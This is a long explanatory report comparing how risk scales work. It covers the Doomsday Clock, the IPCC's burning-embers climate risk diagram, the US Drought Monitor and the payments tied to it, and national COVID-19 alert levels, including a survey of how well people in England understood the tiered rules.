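The Clock gets attention. The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever* (2023) lists headlines about the 2023 change from CNN, NPR, the Associated Press, the New York Times and ABC News, and grudgingly calls the Clock an "amazingly successful public relations stunt". Cirincione says others have tried to create a comparable symbol and none has come close. Bell told 404 Media that traffic to the Bulletin's website was up, but the article gives no figures.

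There is very little research on whether this attention changes anything. Vuori (2010), in *A Timely Prophet*, interprets the Clock's changes as attempts at "securitization", which means presenting a problem as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. It analyzes the scientists' arguments and their symbol but doesn't test how readers responded. The closest experiment, *Nuclear weapons risk communication*, surveyed a diverse national sample of Americans in two periods and found that infographics were the most effective format for messages about preparing for a nuclear attack. Pictures may therefore help, but those messages were about how people could protect themselves, and the Clock gives no such instructions.

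No published study appears to have measured whether changing the Clock's setting affects public opinion or government policy. The Clock's history is also weak evidence of such an effect. Its big moves away from midnight came after governments had signed treaties or begun to disarm, so they show that the board responded to policy but not whether the Clock influenced it.

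## How does the IPCC assign colors to climate risk?

The IPCC's "burning embers" diagram, like the Doomsday Clock, turns experts' judgments about a slow-moving risk into a picture. It is a row of vertical bars, one for each kind of risk, beside a scale of global warming in degrees Celsius. The colors show the level of risk at each amount of warming, and each bar is white at the bottom and turns yellow, red and purple as warming increases. The diagram is a placing scale, but unlike a drought map, it doesn't mark the current level of risk. Readers can find that level by looking up current global warming on the scale.

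The IPCC first published the diagram in 2001, in its Third Assessment Report. Governments had pledged in the 1992 UN climate convention to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but had not said how much warming was dangerous. That depends partly on values, and the IPCC is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. The report therefore described five "reasons for concern" and left governments to decide how much risk to accept.

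### Five bars and four colors

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, whose volume on impacts appeared in 2022, has a bar for each of these:

- Unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs, mountain glaciers, and the Arctic and its Indigenous peoples.
- Extreme weather events, meaning the harm from heatwaves, heavy rain, drought, wildfires and coastal flooding.
- Distribution of impacts, or harm that falls disproportionately on particular groups.
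- Global aggregate impacts, which are worldwide totals in a single measure, such as money, lives or species lost.
- Large-scale singular events, which are large, abrupt and sometimes irreversible changes such as the disintegration of an ice sheet.

Because the diagram gives each danger its own bar, an improvement in one can't hide a deterioration in another, as it can on the Doomsday Clock. All five bars use the same four levels.

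| Color | Risk | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| White | Undetectable | Scientists cannot detect any impacts and attribute them to climate change |
| Yellow | Moderate | They can do both, with at least medium confidence |
| Red | High | Impacts are severe and widespread |
| Purple | Very high | Severe impacts are very likely and either irreversible or persistent, and people or ecosystems have limited ability to adapt |

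A bar changes from white to yellow based on what scientists can demonstrate, and only the changes to red and purple depend on how bad the harm is. A bar can therefore be white at a temperature where climate change is already doing damage, if scientists can't yet distinguish that damage from natural variation.

According to the Met Office's *Reasons for concern* page, the bar for large-scale singular events turns from white to yellow between 0.7°C and 1°C of warming above the preindustrial level, from yellow to red between 1.5°C and 2.5°C, and from red to purple between 2.5°C and 4°C. The world had warmed by 1.09°C when the IPCC drew the bar, so the risk was already moderate. At 2°C it would be between moderate and high. The IPCC had high confidence in the first range, medium confidence in the second and low confidence in the third, because projections of sea-level rise become much less certain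 at higher temperatures.

The temperature scale's drawback is that the bars contain no dates. An ice sheet that starts melting at a given temperature could take a thousand years to melt, which would give coastal cities time to adapt or move, or two centuries, which would give them much less.

### How authors choose the temperatures

For his doctoral thesis, the geographer Mahony interviewed 13 scientists involved in the first diagram. He found that its creators had few studies linking damage to particular temperatures and filled the gaps with their own judgment. One early version ran from green to red, like the "traffic light" diagrams that climate researchers had used around 1990. They dropped the green because people took it to mean that there was no risk. Another draft had some blue in the bar for global aggregate impacts, because several studies had found that slight warming would bring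 net economic gains. They removed the blue because other studies had found losses even from slight warming.

One economist told Mahony that the authors ended up with more red than they had agreed on, because everyone was exhausted from arguing and assumed that nobody would take the diagram seriously. This is one participant's memory, and the authors kept no systematic record to check it against.

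The process has since become more formal. *Burning Embers* (Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, 2020), a review of the method by researchers who include several IPCC authors, traces the changes. For the Fifth Assessment Report in 2014, authors from across the volume on impacts identified 102 "key risks", and the embers team checked its judgments against them. In 2019, the IPCC's special report on land introduced structured expert elicitation, a set procedure for collecting and combining specialists' judgments. The Sixth Assessment Report kept the 2014 method for the five main bars but added a structured approach. The land report is the clearest example of how such an approach works.

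The researchers first extracted findings from more than 300 articles into a shared database and agreed on what each risk level would mean. For example, they counted a risk as moderate if climate change was likely to harm fewer than a million people, or 50 million to 300 million hectares of land.

Eight of the report's authors then worked separately. For each change of color, they wrote down the lowest and highest temperatures at which it might happen, a best estimate, and their reasons. The organizers removed the names, plotted the answers and showed them to the whole group. In a second round, the experts could revise their estimates, and they typically reread the studies on points where they differed from the others.

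In the third round, a facilitator led a discussion. For each bar, one expert proposed temperatures and presented the studies behind them, and the group talked until it reached consensus. Much of the disagreement about purple was over terminology, and the range narrowed once the group agreed on what counted as a limit to adaptation.

The experts also had to state their confidence in each range. A narrower range is more useful to a government but less likely to be right. For one color change in the Sixth Assessment Report's bar on global aggregate impacts, the authors gave two ranges and expressed more confidence in the wider one.

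Finally, the diagram goes through the IPCC's ordinary review, in which outside experts and governments comment on drafts. If it is to appear in the summary for policymakers, government delegates must also approve it when they go through the summary line by line (O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck, *Inside the IPCC*, 2024).

This procedure is a large improvement on 2001, mainly because the experts commit themselves before they hear from senior colleagues. It also doesn't force agreement. On food supply stability, the experts' estimates for the first and last color changes converged between the first two rounds, but their estimates for the change from moderate to high barely moved. The published bar shows only the final consensus, and critics have asked the IPCC to publish the full range of individual judgments. Eight people is also a small group, and Zommers and colleagues recommend more varied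 experts and a moderator from outside the author team.

Other teams have used different methods. For sea-level rise, the IPCC's 2019 report on the oceans scored nine indicators of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, subtracted points for protective measures, and converted the total, between 0 and 75, into a color. The team writing about Central and South America for the Sixth Assessment Report drafted a diagram but deleted it, telling reviewers that it had had difficulty carrying out the elicitation.

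### The missing diagram of 2007

The Fourth Assessment Report, published in 2007, has no updated version of the embers, but its text reassesses the five reasons for concern and finds higher risks than in 2001.

The best-known explanation comes from Stephen Schneider, who helped lead the chapter. He told a journalist that "four fossil fuel dependent countries accepted the text but refused the figure", apparently because they considered it too much of a judgment. In *The Colour of Risk*, Mahony and Hulme (2012) quote this remark but add several less dramatic reasons. Many of the chapter's authors were new and did not want to adopt the previous report's framework wholesale. Some of them decided to update the diagram only late in the process and presented it at the final meeting with governments. Because it was not in the chapter, delegations could object on procedural grounds. Time was short,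 and some senior people in the working group also disliked the framework.

Schneider's account is compatible with this one, because a government that disliked the diagram would have welcomed a procedural reason to reject it. The same delegations accepted the judgments in words, which are much easier to overlook than a bar that has turned red.

Journal reviewers, as well as oil producers, were uncomfortable with the diagram. When a group made up largely of the chapter's authors submitted the update to *Nature* and *Science*, reviewers criticized its "subjective nature" and asked for judgments that others could trace. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* finally published it in 2009 as *Assessing dangerous climate change*. The reviewers had a point, since the chapter's authors had settled the colors by discussion, without the formal rounds that came ten years later.

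Governments had already disagreed about the first diagram in 2001. In comments that Mahony found in the review files, an American reviewer called the evidence on impacts "very speculative" and doubted it was good enough to inform policy. A German reviewer complained that the colors changed too late, since corals were already bleaching and glaciers were shrinking.

### Why has the red moved down the bars?

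The assessed risk at a given temperature has generally risen from one report to the next. The average midpoint between moderate and high risk fell by 1.35°C between the 2001 diagram and the 2009 update. For large-scale singular events, the temperature at which risk becomes high fell from about 5.5°C in 2001 to below 2°C in a 2018 IPCC special report. Between the Fifth and Sixth Assessment Reports, several color changes moved to temperatures roughly another degree lower. According to Greenpeace's *After purple, will we be heading towards black?*, all five bars reach purple in the Sixth Report, compared with two in the Fifth.

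The world can move up a bar because it has warmed, and the colors can move down the bar because scientists have changed their assessment. The Doomsday Clock's single setting mixes these two kinds of change, but readers can separate them in the embers. Most of the movement between reports comes from changed assessments.

The shift could have come from new evidence, new definitions or new authors. Zommers and colleagues think new evidence explains most of it, although they did not attempt a full analysis. Their case is most convincing for ice sheets. Researchers had found that large amounts of ice melted during the last warm period between ice ages, when the world was at most 2°C warmer than in preindustrial times, and later observations suggested that part of the West Antarctic ice sheet was already becoming unstable. Those findings would have been a good reason to move the red down to lower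 temperatures.

The definitions of the colors have also changed. The 2001 report used broad bands of temperature and had no purple. Since 2014, yellow has required evidence that climate change caused the impacts. This probably explains why the bar for extreme weather changed color at slightly higher temperatures in the 2014 report than in the 2009 update, which made the risk look smaller. Revised estimates of past warming had little effect. Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*, calculate that the revision between the last two assessments would have shifted the colors by only 0.08°C.

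The influence of new authors is harder to rule out. Only two of the 2007 chapter's 19 authors had worked on its predecessor, and this was also when the assessed risks rose most. Separating the effect of new authors from that of new evidence would have required asking the new team to judge the old literature. But if later panels had simply been more pessimistic, all the bars would probably have shifted together, and some transitions hardly moved. New evidence is therefore the best explanation overall, though this is less certain for the jump between 2001 and 2009 than for the later ones.

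Marbaix and colleagues have made such comparisons easier by collecting every ember from the IPCC's reports in one database. Almost 90% of the embers come from the Sixth Assessment Report and the special reports that preceded it, because by then authors had begun to draw them for particular risks, such as wildfire or heat deaths, and for particular continents. Only the five reasons for concern have been assessed several times so far, so for most other risks the database provides a baseline for future comparisons.

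It can also be used to check the main bars. Marbaix and colleagues took 121 specific embers, leaving out those that assumed high adaptation, and found the median risk at each temperature. The median rose from moderate to high between 1.5°C and 2°C in the regional assessments, and between 1.5°C and 2.3°C in the global ones. These results are close to the IPCC's separate bars for the distribution of impacts and for global aggregate impacts. The check is only partly independent, since both sets of bars come from the IPCC and draw on much of the same literature. There are also no regional bars for Asia or South America.

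### What does "high" mean?

The definition of high risk leaves a lot to judgment. Impacts must be "severe and widespread" and rate as high on at least one of several criteria, including the size of the consequences, their likelihood, how long they last, and how well people can respond. A bar may therefore be red mainly because the harm would be enormous or mainly because it would be nearly certain. The American terror colors had the same defect, and the IPCC's definition improves on them only by naming the criteria.

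Numerical thresholds help, such as the land report's thresholds for people and hectares, but one that suits food supplies can't be used for coral reefs. The IPCC also can't say how much each system matters. It drew up seven criteria for the 2007 report and deliberately left the seventh, the importance of the system at risk, to policymakers. Two red bars therefore don't necessarily represent equal harm, and averaging risk levels requires an arbitrary choice of scores. When Marbaix and colleagues calculate an average, they score moderate risk as 1, high as 2 and very high as 3, which makes a high risk count twice as much as a moderate one. They prefer the median partly for this reason.

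The IPCC blurred the boundaries between colors in its 2001 diagram so that nobody would read them as sharp thresholds. Some readers did so anyway. In 2004 the climate scientists Mastrandrea and Schneider marked the point where each bar began to turn red, treated those points as estimates of where "dangerous" climate change begins, and calculated that strong policies could cut the probability of reaching it from about 45% to near zero. Schneider was an IPCC author himself, so this was hardly a naive misreading. *Climate change and the geographies of objectivity* (Mahony, 2015) describes how people have used the diagram to argue both for and against the existence of a global danger threshold.

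Printing without color can also mislead readers. The main chapter of the 2001 report was printed in shades of gray, and the German reviewer warned that in black and white, serious effects seemed to begin only at 2°C or 3°C.

### Adaptation and the next assessment

Each bar requires an assumption about what people will do to protect themselves. The five main bars in the Sixth Assessment Report are based on little or no adaptation beyond small, local adjustments to existing practice. Sharing this assumption makes the bars comparable, but it also means they are not forecasts of the harm that will occur.

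The assumed level of adaptation makes a big difference. A 2018 IPCC report rated the risk of heat-related illness and death between somewhat above moderate and high for warming of 1.5°C to 2.5°C. When the Sixth Assessment Report considered three levels of adaptation for the same risk and temperatures, the ratings ranged from moderate to very high. Across the human systems in their database, Marbaix and colleagues find that high adaptation reduces the median risk at 2°C from high to moderate. They advise caution, because IPCC authors have compared levels of adaptation for only about a quarter of the risks, and often not above 2°C or 3°C. The IPCC also has no agreed definition of "high adaptation". In one chapter it means a combination of specific measures, and in others it means living in a richer, more equal and better-governed world, where fewer people would be exposed.

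For the Seventh Assessment Report, Marbaix and colleagues propose using common adaptation scenarios, making bars for every region, and writing down the reason for each change of color while the experts are still making their judgments. Many existing bars lack such explanations, which may be impossible to reconstruct years later. The IPCC plans to update its technical guidelines on impacts and adaptation, and could use the update to standardize some of these practices.

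They also suggest embers for "overshoot", in which warming passes a limit such as 1.5°C and later falls back. The current bars would show the same color at 1.5°C whether temperatures were rising or falling, even though a species that died out at 2°C would still be extinct.

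## How does the US Drought Monitor combine data and judgment?

The US Drought Monitor is a weekly map that shows how dry each part of the United States and its territories is compared with that place's own past. The National Drought Mitigation Center at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln has produced it since 1999 with two federal agencies, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Like the IPCC's burning embers, it turns measurements and expert judgment into colors. But the experts who draw it have only about two working days to review the latest data, and the color they choose can affect whether ranchers receive federal money.

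### Five categories

The U.S. Drought Monitor's *Drought Classification* gives the ranges below. Only D1 to D4 count as drought, while D0 marks places that may be entering or recovering from drought.

| Category | Description | Percentile for most indicators | Standardized Precipitation Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | Abnormally dry | 20 to 30 | −0.5 to −0.79 |
| D1 | Moderate drought | 10 to 20 | −0.8 to −1.29 |
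| D2 | Severe drought | 5 to 10 | −1.3 to −1.59 |
| D3 | Extreme drought | 2 to 5 | −1.6 to −1.99 |
| D4 | Exceptional drought | 0 to 2 | −2.0 or less |

A percentile is a rank within past records. The National Drought Mitigation Center's *How are the Drought Categories Assigned?* illustrates this with 100 years of precipitation at a Nebraska station, where the wettest year, 2007, had just over 39 inches and the driest, 2012, about 11½. The two driest years fall in D4, the next three in D3, the next five in D2 and the next ten in D1. If the future resembles the record, D4 conditions should therefore occur about two years in a hundred. The Standardized Precipitation Index measures much the same thing in standard deviations from normal. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of values lie below −2, so the percentile and index columns nearly agree.

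Percentiles allow very different climates to share one scale. According to the Colorado Climate Center's *US Drought Monitor 101* (2026), an average year's precipitation in Alamosa, in a dry mountain valley, would count as exceptional drought (D4) in Fort Collins, in the same state. The thresholds also vary with the time of year. The categories measure how rare the dryness is, which is only a rough guide to how much harm it does. Even in a stable climate, roughly 60 of the country's about 3,000 counties would be at D4, shown in dark red on the map, in an average week.

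### What the authors look at

Drought Monitor authors consult dozens of indicators, including precipitation, streamflow, reservoir levels, snowpack, soil moisture, groundwater, vegetation health and heat-driven evaporation. The table in the National Weather Service's *Drought Severity Classifications* matches drought categories to ranges of several standard measures, including modeled soil moisture, weekly streamflow and the Palmer Drought Index, an older measure that combines rainfall and temperature.

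These can disagree because drought affects different things at different speeds. A few hot, rainless weeks can ruin a corn crop without affecting a reservoir, and a winter with little snow can leave rivers low long after spring rain has turned the fields green. The map therefore labels droughts by duration. "S" marks a short-term drought, typically under six months, which mostly affects crops and grassland. "L" marks a long-term one, which affects rivers, groundwater and ecosystems, and "SL" marks both. But each place gets only one color for severity. In the summer of 2020, for example, New Mexico was in a long drought interrupted by rain. Richard Heim, a NOAA scientist and one of the map's authors, explains in NOAA's *The Making of a Drought Map* that the authors chose to show the long-term conditions there.

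### From Monday to Thursday

One person draws each map. The authors come from the three partner institutions and usually serve two weeks at a time. USDA Climate Hubs' *Making the U.S. Drought Monitor* describes the routine.

On Monday morning the author opens the previous week's map, along with any notes from the last author about areas to watch. The author then downloads data from dozens of sites, overlays maps of different indicators, and looks for the category that most of them support. The makers call this "convergence of evidence". Data collection stops at 8 a.m. Eastern time on Tuesday, so rain that falls on Wednesday doesn't count until the next map.

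Between Monday morning and Wednesday afternoon, the author normally sends three or four drafts to more than 450 local experts, including state climatologists, university extension staff and federal employees. They reply with corrections and reports of local conditions. In NPR's *There's a lot at stake in the weekly U.S. drought map* (2018), Bolinger, a Colorado contributor, describes asking farmers and ranchers about recent rain. One went to put in a wooden post and found the surface wet but the soil bone dry three inches down, so Bolinger concluded that the rain had not been enough. Members of the public can also send in reports, but an author cannot change a category based on those alone.

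The author finishes on Wednesday afternoon, processing takes about 15 hours, and the center releases the map at 8:30 on Thursday morning. According to the U.S. Drought Monitor's *What is the USDM?*, authors by convention can raise a drought's rating by at most one category a week, though they can lower it faster after a major storm, and nobody revises a map after publication.

### One county, three answers

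Suppose a ranching county in the mountain West was at D1 last week. It is now mid-June, and three indicators point to three different categories.

| Indicator | Percentile | Category it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall over the last three months | 35 | None |
| Soil moisture | 14 | D1 |
| Streamflow | 4 | D3 |

The average percentile is about 18, which would be D1. But the author doesn't have to weigh the indicators equally, and winter snowpack matters more to the water supply in the West than in the East. Here the snowpack was at the 6th percentile, and precipitation over the past year is at the 8th. Both are in the D2 range, and they explain why the river is low despite a reasonably wet spring. Ranchers also report shrinking stock ponds. The author drafts D2 for the whole county.

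The state climatologist then writes back with two objections. The stream gauge is just below an irrigation canal, so it exaggerates how dry the river is, and storms have soaked the ground a foot deep in the northern third of the county. The author leaves the north at D1, keeps the south at D2 and adds an "L" for long-term drought. Even if the gauge had been accurate, the author would have had to wait a week to assign D3, because the county started at D1.

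Another competent author might have given more weight to the spring rain and left the whole county at D1, and no formula would show that either author was wrong.

In May 2026, a volunteer near Hayden, Colorado, reported wetter conditions than normal while the map showed the area in severe drought. Both were right, the volunteer about recent precipitation and the map about the longer-term water shortage. The Colorado Climate Center explains that April and May had been wet, but the winter had been warm and dry, and the Yampa River, the main source of irrigation water there, was very low.

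### What a category is worth

The largest program that the Drought Monitor triggers directly is the Livestock Forage Disaster Program, which compensates ranchers when drought damages their grazing land. Payments depend on a county's drought category and how long it lasts during the normal grazing period. Until recently, ranchers needed eight consecutive weeks of D2 to receive one monthly payment. A law President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 cut this to four weeks and added a second payment for longer spells. USDA (2026) announced the change on 8 July 2026 and made it retroactive to 1 January. The triggers are now as follows.

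| Drought in the county | Monthly payments |
|---|---|
| D2 for four consecutive weeks | 1 |
| D2 for seven of eight consecutive weeks | 2 |
| D3 at any time | 3 |
| D3 for at least four weeks, or D4 at any time | 4 |
| D4 for four weeks, not necessarily consecutive | 5 |

Each drought payment is 60% of an estimated monthly feed cost, or $12,000 for a rancher whose estimated cost is $20,000. That rancher would receive nothing after three weeks of D2 and $12,000 after a fourth. If the author then moved the county to D3, even for one week, the total would rise to $36,000. According to a USDA fact sheet, four weeks of D3 count if they occur "in any area of the county", so a D3 area that barely crosses the county boundary can affect payments to ranchers many miles away. Congressional Research Service's *Farm Bill Primer* (2026) gives a limit of $125,000 per producer per year.

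The Livestock Forage Disaster Program paid out more than $12 billion between 2008 and 2022, in 2022 dollars, according to Hrozencik's *Livestock Forage Disaster Program payments highest during years with severe, widespread drought* (2024). Payments peaked at over $3 billion in 2012, according to *LFP payments highest during years with severe drought* (Western Livestock Journal, 2024). In *Supplemental Disaster Assistance Programs, Marketing Assistance Loans, and Sugar Provisions* (Federal Register, 2026), the US Department of Agriculture estimates that the changes to the program will add $343 million a year.

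Congress has also tied other payments to the forage payments. RFD-TV's *USDA* reports that ranchers received extra relief for drought and wildfire in 2023 and 2024, calculated as 43.2% of their forage payments and worth more than $1.289 billion in all. The map also affects fast-track disaster designations, low-interest loans, emergency haying and grazing on conservation land, and tax deferral for ranchers who have to sell animals because of drought.

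The author's choice of drought category can decide whether anyone in a county qualifies for USDA payments. If a rancher meets the other conditions and applies, USDA has to pay, as Whitt (2024) explains in *Livestock Forage Disaster Program (LFP)*. The makers' website says the Monitor "does not in itself trigger any political actions", which is true in the sense that its authors don't hand out money.

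Unlike the flood measures that the cost-loss rule describes, these payments compensate for a loss instead of preventing it. According to Whitt, ranchers generally receive the money in the calendar year after the drought, which is late for those who need to buy hay during it. The triggers are also cruder than the map, because they use the drought category without distinguishing short-term from long-term drought. A county could therefore qualify because its rivers are low, even if spring rain has been good for its grass.

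### Pressure on the authors

Heim says farmers and ranchers have "bombarded" the authors with emails and phone calls asking for D3. Some call their representatives in Congress, who call the scientists. He describes needing "force fields" against harassment and political influence. Every map gives its author's name and contact details, which makes them accountable but also easy to reach.

The routine offers some protection against an author who wants to help one county. That author would have to start from a colleague's map, get the change past several hundred readers, and hand over to somebody else within a couple of weeks. The authors also don't decide who gets paid. The WHO's 2009 Emergency Committee, whose members were anonymous and served for more than a year, had much less of this protection.

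The local experts are a possible weak point, however. The author relies on them because they know the area, so they may also know the ranchers who would benefit. Some of these experts work for the Farm Service Agency, which runs USDA's forage program. Heim insists that the map is "totally objective", but he also says that authors have to make "a judgment call" when indicators conflict, and sympathy for the ranchers could influence that call. His account is good evidence that people apply pressure, but weak evidence about whether the pressure works. A better test would compare counties with similar indicators to see whether those with more cattle reach D2 or D3 sooner during the grazing season.

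Government auditors estimated that 13.7% of the money the program paid in fiscal year 2023, or $168.6 million, was improper, and the rate was above 10% again in 2024. But they traced the errors to the local offices that process claims, so the errors don't suggest that anyone distorted the map.

Federal cuts could damage the network less visibly. The Natural Resources Conservation Service, a USDA agency whose staff are among the local experts, shrank from 11,817 employees to 9,160 during 2025, according to KJZZ's *Spending on Colorado River water conservation down by 70% under Trump administration* (2026). Congress also cut funding for USDA's regional climate hubs, according to KBIA's *Farmers may lose a USDA program that helps them adapt to climate* (2026). Neither article connects these cuts to the Monitor, which was still reporting conditions in late October 2026. If the cuts do harm it,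 local experts would probably send fewer replies to the drafts, and readers couldn't tell from the map that it included fewer local corrections.

### How closely does it follow drought?

The most substantial evaluation, *Emergent Trends Complicate the Interpretation of the United States Drought Monitor (USDM)* (Li, Smerdon and colleagues, 2024), examined how much time each part of the country spent in each category between 2000 and 2022, and compared the trends with changes in the climate, including precipitation and soil moisture. It found that the map gives an accurate and reliable picture of conditions at a given moment, as Smith (2024) reports in *The US Drought Monitor is a critical tool for the arid West*. Some agreement is inevitable, because the people who draw the map use rainfall and soil moisture data, but the finding still shows that their adjustments haven't made the map diverge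 from the physical evidence.

Consistency between authors is harder to establish. Each author starts from the previous week's map, which keeps the maps steady from week to week but can also carry one author's mistake into the next author's map. Measuring how much the choice of author matters would require two authors to map the same week separately, and normally only one author draws each map.

The map must lag behind a drought that develops very quickly. If a county goes from normal to severely dry within days, the one-category rule means it passes through D0 and D1 and reaches D2 on the third weekly map. Ranchers need three more weeks at D2 to qualify for one payment, which they do on the sixth map. Under the old rule, they would have qualified on the tenth. If the county's rating kept rising by one category a week, it would reach D3 on the fourth map, and ranchers would immediately qualify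 for three payments.

There is no such limit on how quickly an area's rating can improve, but authors are cautious there too, since one or two rains seldom end a long drought. The damage can also outlast the dry weather. In June 2024, after two wet winters, the map showed most of California and the Southwest out of the worst categories, although groundwater was still depleted and Lake Mead, a large Colorado River reservoir, was only about 35% full. Justin Mankin, a co-author of the study, complained that the map hardly reflected these "central banks for the water economy of the West".

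A local water shortage can also occur without the area reaching D4, the top category. Southern California was never in D4 during the study period, even though millions of people in and around Los Angeles came under their strictest water restrictions ever. The map is a poor guide to whether a large city will run short, because large cities usually draw water from several places.

### Percentiles in a drying climate

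Li and colleagues' most important finding is that parts of California were in D4 18% of the time, or about four years in total, when by definition it should have been 2%. The Monitor started just as the Southwest entered its driest 22-year period in at least 1,200 years.

The categories depend on which years the authors compare the present with. In a hypothetical example, a river falls to a certain low level in only one of its first 50 years on record, or 2% of years, so that level counts as D4. Over the next 20 years, the river falls that low eight times. Compared with the first 50 years, the river is at D4 in 40% of those 20 years. Across all 70 years, the river has fallen that low nine times, or in 13% of years, so the level counts only as D1. If the authors used only the latest 20 years, the level would be at the 40th percentile and wouldn't even count as abnormally dry.

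Each of these answers is valid for a different purpose. Comparing current conditions with an old reference period shows how much drier the region has become, but eventually the map shows the region in red almost permanently. A recent reference period shows whether this year is unusual for the present climate, but hides the long-term drying. The Monitor has not deliberately corrected for the drying of the Southwest, but its thresholds still shift as dry years enter the records. The Colorado Climate Center says dryness that ranked as D3 thirty years ago might now rank as only D1 or D2.

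Smith says the researchers suggest, among other reforms, extending the baseline to include the wetter decades before the current dry period, which is supposed to make extremes less frequent. That would lower D4's share of the whole record. But also using the longer record to calculate percentiles would make today's conditions look even more extreme, because the comparison would include more wet years.

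Another idea is to add a "super-exceptional" category beyond D4. This would at least separate bad years from terrible ones, but it is difficult where records are short. Tower, a weather station in Colorado's mountains, has a little over 45 years of data, so its driest year alone makes up about 2% of the record, leaving hardly any room to define something rarer.

Mark Svoboda, who co-founded the Monitor and directs the National Drought Mitigation Center, replies that it "was never intended to be a climate change indicator". He says it assesses current drought, and that reservoir monitors are better for judging water supplies. Lake Mead will probably never fill again, so a map that reflected its level would stay red indefinitely. He also points out that earlier droughts lasting decades have given way to wetter periods, and nobody yet knows whether this one will. This is a fair defense of the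 map as a description of current conditions, but it is less convincing as a defense of the payments, which are based on the assumption that severe drought is an occasional emergency. Jason Smerdon, who also worked on the study, argues that a region that is always dark red needs different planning and a different kind of relief.

Changing the definition of normal would also change who gets paid, as Svoboda notes. With a drier normal, many ranchers in the Southwest would lose payments without getting any more rain. Congress has instead expanded payments to cover shorter spells of D2. Even before that change, a USDA study that Whitt cites estimated that climate change could raise the program's payments by 45% to 135% by the end of the century.

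## Did people understand national COVID-19 alert levels?

COVID-19 alert levels depended much more on public understanding than drought levels do. People had to know their level and its rules, and then follow those rules, whereas a rancher can qualify for a drought payment without knowing what D2 means. In a survey in England in October 2020, 84% of people knew their local level. But among respondents who had recently met friends or relatives from another household, only about half knew the rules for doing so.

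### Six national scales

The table compares six scales from four countries. On the numbered ones, a higher number was worse.

| Scale | What a level described | Main indicators | Did the indicators decide the level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, four alert levels, March 2020 to December 2021 | Danger and rules together | Spread of the virus; capacity to test, trace and treat | No. Cabinet also weighed the economy and public support |
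| New Zealand, red, orange and green "traffic lights", December 2021 to September 2022 | Rules, many of them looser for vaccinated people | Vaccination, spread, hospital capacity | No. Ministers decided |
| UK, five alert levels, from May 2020 | Danger | Infections, their growth, pressure on hospitals | No. Medical officials used their judgment |
| England, three tiers, from October 2020 | Rules for an area | Infections, their growth, age distribution, hospital capacity | No. Ministers assigned each area |
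| Ireland, five levels, from September 2020 | Rules for a county or the country | Infections, hospital admissions, deaths | No. In October 2020 ministers chose level 3 when their health advisers recommended 5 |
| South Africa, five levels, from May 2020 | Rules, linked to the danger | Spread of the virus, readiness of hospitals | No. Ministers decided |

None of these scales used an indicator to set the level automatically. This left room for politics, but strict thresholds would have had problems too. Rohan, Bochner and colleagues (2026), in *COVID-19 alert level systems*, interviewed 18 senior officials from eight jurisdictions, including New Zealand, South Africa and the UK. Every jurisdiction had struggled to get the data it needed. Early in the pandemic there were too few tests, and later many infections went unreported, so a threshold of 100 cases per 100,000 people would have indicated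 a different level of infection in April 2020 than in January 2022. Officials came to see hospital capacity as the most important measure, although hospitals fill up only some time after infections rise.

None of the eight had formally evaluated its alert levels. The officials generally thought the levels had been useful, but they had helped design or run them, so their opinion is weak evidence that the public understood them.

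### England's two scales

On 10 May 2020 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told the public that a new UK alert level would determine how strict social distancing had to be. A slide gave the level as R, the average number of people each infected person infects, plus the number of infections. That sum could not produce a level from one to five, because R was about 1 and there were many thousands of infections. The written definitions were clearer. Level 3 meant that the virus was in general circulation, level 4 that transmission was high or rising exponentially, and level 5 that the epidemic might also overwhelm the health services.

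These definitions contained no rules, and the government changed the rules in England on a separate schedule.

| Date | UK alert level | Rules in England |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2020 | 4 | Groups of six may meet outdoors; some school classes return |
| 4 July 2020 | 3 | Pubs and restaurants reopen |
| 14 October 2020 | 4 | Three tiers |
| 5 November 2020 | 4 | National lockdown |
| 2 December 2020 | 4 | Stricter tiers |
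| 4 January 2021 | 5 | Johnson announces another national lockdown |
| 19 July 2021 | 3 | Most legal limits end |

Level 4 therefore covered two versions of the tiers and a national lockdown, while level 3 covered both the cautious reopening of July 2020 and the end of most restrictions a year later. Some of this was reasonable, because by July 2021 most adults had had two doses of vaccine, which made the same amount of virus less dangerous. But people could not tell from the level how strict the rules were, although Johnson had promised they would be able to.

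The tiers were supposed to simplify a patchwork of local restrictions. But the government also called them "local COVID alert levels", and named them medium, high and very high. In October 2020 a person in a tier 1 area was under UK alert level 4 and a local alert level of "medium", the lowest of the three. In December ministers added a fourth tier, and London was in tier 4 while the UK was, by coincidence, at level 4. Scotland and Wales had numbered scales of their own.

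The idea for the UK scale came from terrorism threat levels, which officials thought had worked well, according to Rohan and colleagues. The new agency that developed the COVID-19 scale, the Joint Biosecurity Centre, recruited several people from the intelligence services. Britain's terrorism system also has separate scales for danger and response, but its response levels are instructions for security staff, which most of the public can ignore. In the pandemic everybody needed to know the rules, but the UK alert level came with no specific instructions for them. It also took no account of local differences, so a remote part of Wales could be at level 4 along with everywhere else.

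How many people actually mixed up the two scales is unknown. The main English survey asked only about the tiers.

### Knowing the level, knowing the rules and following them

Smith, Potts and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered restrictions for COVID-19 in England*, analyzed an online survey of 1,728 people conducted from 26 to 28 October 2020, two weeks after the tiers began. Participants chose their tier from a list, which is easier than remembering it unprompted, and the researchers checked each answer against the participant's postcode. In tier 1, 84% answered correctly, as did 81% in tier 2 and 89% in tier 3.

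The survey also tested whether people knew specific rules. These are the results on whether up to six people from different households could meet in three kinds of place.

| Place | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public outdoor space, such as a park | Allowed; 81% correct | Allowed; 67% correct | Allowed; 52% correct |
| Private garden | Allowed; 73% correct | Allowed; 53% correct | Banned; 74% correct |
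| Indoors | Allowed; 66% correct | Banned; 68% correct | Banned; 76% correct |

In every tier, the question people most often got wrong was about a meeting that was still allowed. In tier 3, 38% wrongly thought they couldn't meet in a park, and in tier 2, 36% wrongly thought they couldn't meet in a garden. These mistakes may have kept some people from seeing each other, but they didn't spread the virus. Fewer people made the more dangerous mistake of thinking that a banned meeting was allowed. In tier 2, 21% thought that six people from different households could meet indoors, and in tier 3, 16% did.

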